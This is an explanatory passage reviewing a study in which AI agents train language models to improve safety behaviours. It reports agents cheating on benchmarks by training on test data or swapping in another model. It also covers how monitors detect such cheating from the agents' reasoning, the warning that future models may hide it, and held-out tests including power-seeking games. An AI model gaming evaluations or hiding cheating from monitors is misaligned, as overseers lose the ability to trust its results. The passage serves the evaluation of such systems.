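As with MLE-bench's log check, the monitor's miss rate is unknown, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner report no test with planted violations. If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 5%. The confirming model was the same one that had done the research, so it might apply the agents' standard of what is acceptable.

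Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Excluding a cheating run removes the benefit of cheating only if someone detects it. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents also train language models, uses a similar penalty. When a language-model judge finds that an agent trained on test data or swapped in another model, the agent gets the score of the untrained model. An honest agent that the judge wrongly flags therefore loses credit for all its progress.

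### Results on the withheld benchmarks

For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the gains were not just luck or cheating on the visible benchmarks. Beating the untrained model doesn't confirm the size of the gains, because even a small gain would do that. The researchers acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

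Some of the withheld benchmarks were also closely related to the visible ones. For power seeking, the agents optimised behaviour in a set of text adventure games, and the withheld test used other games from the same collection.

The researchers then used the withheld results to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They ran the final test with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents new scenarios and another judges the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark at a time, the gains did not carry over to the withheld benchmark.
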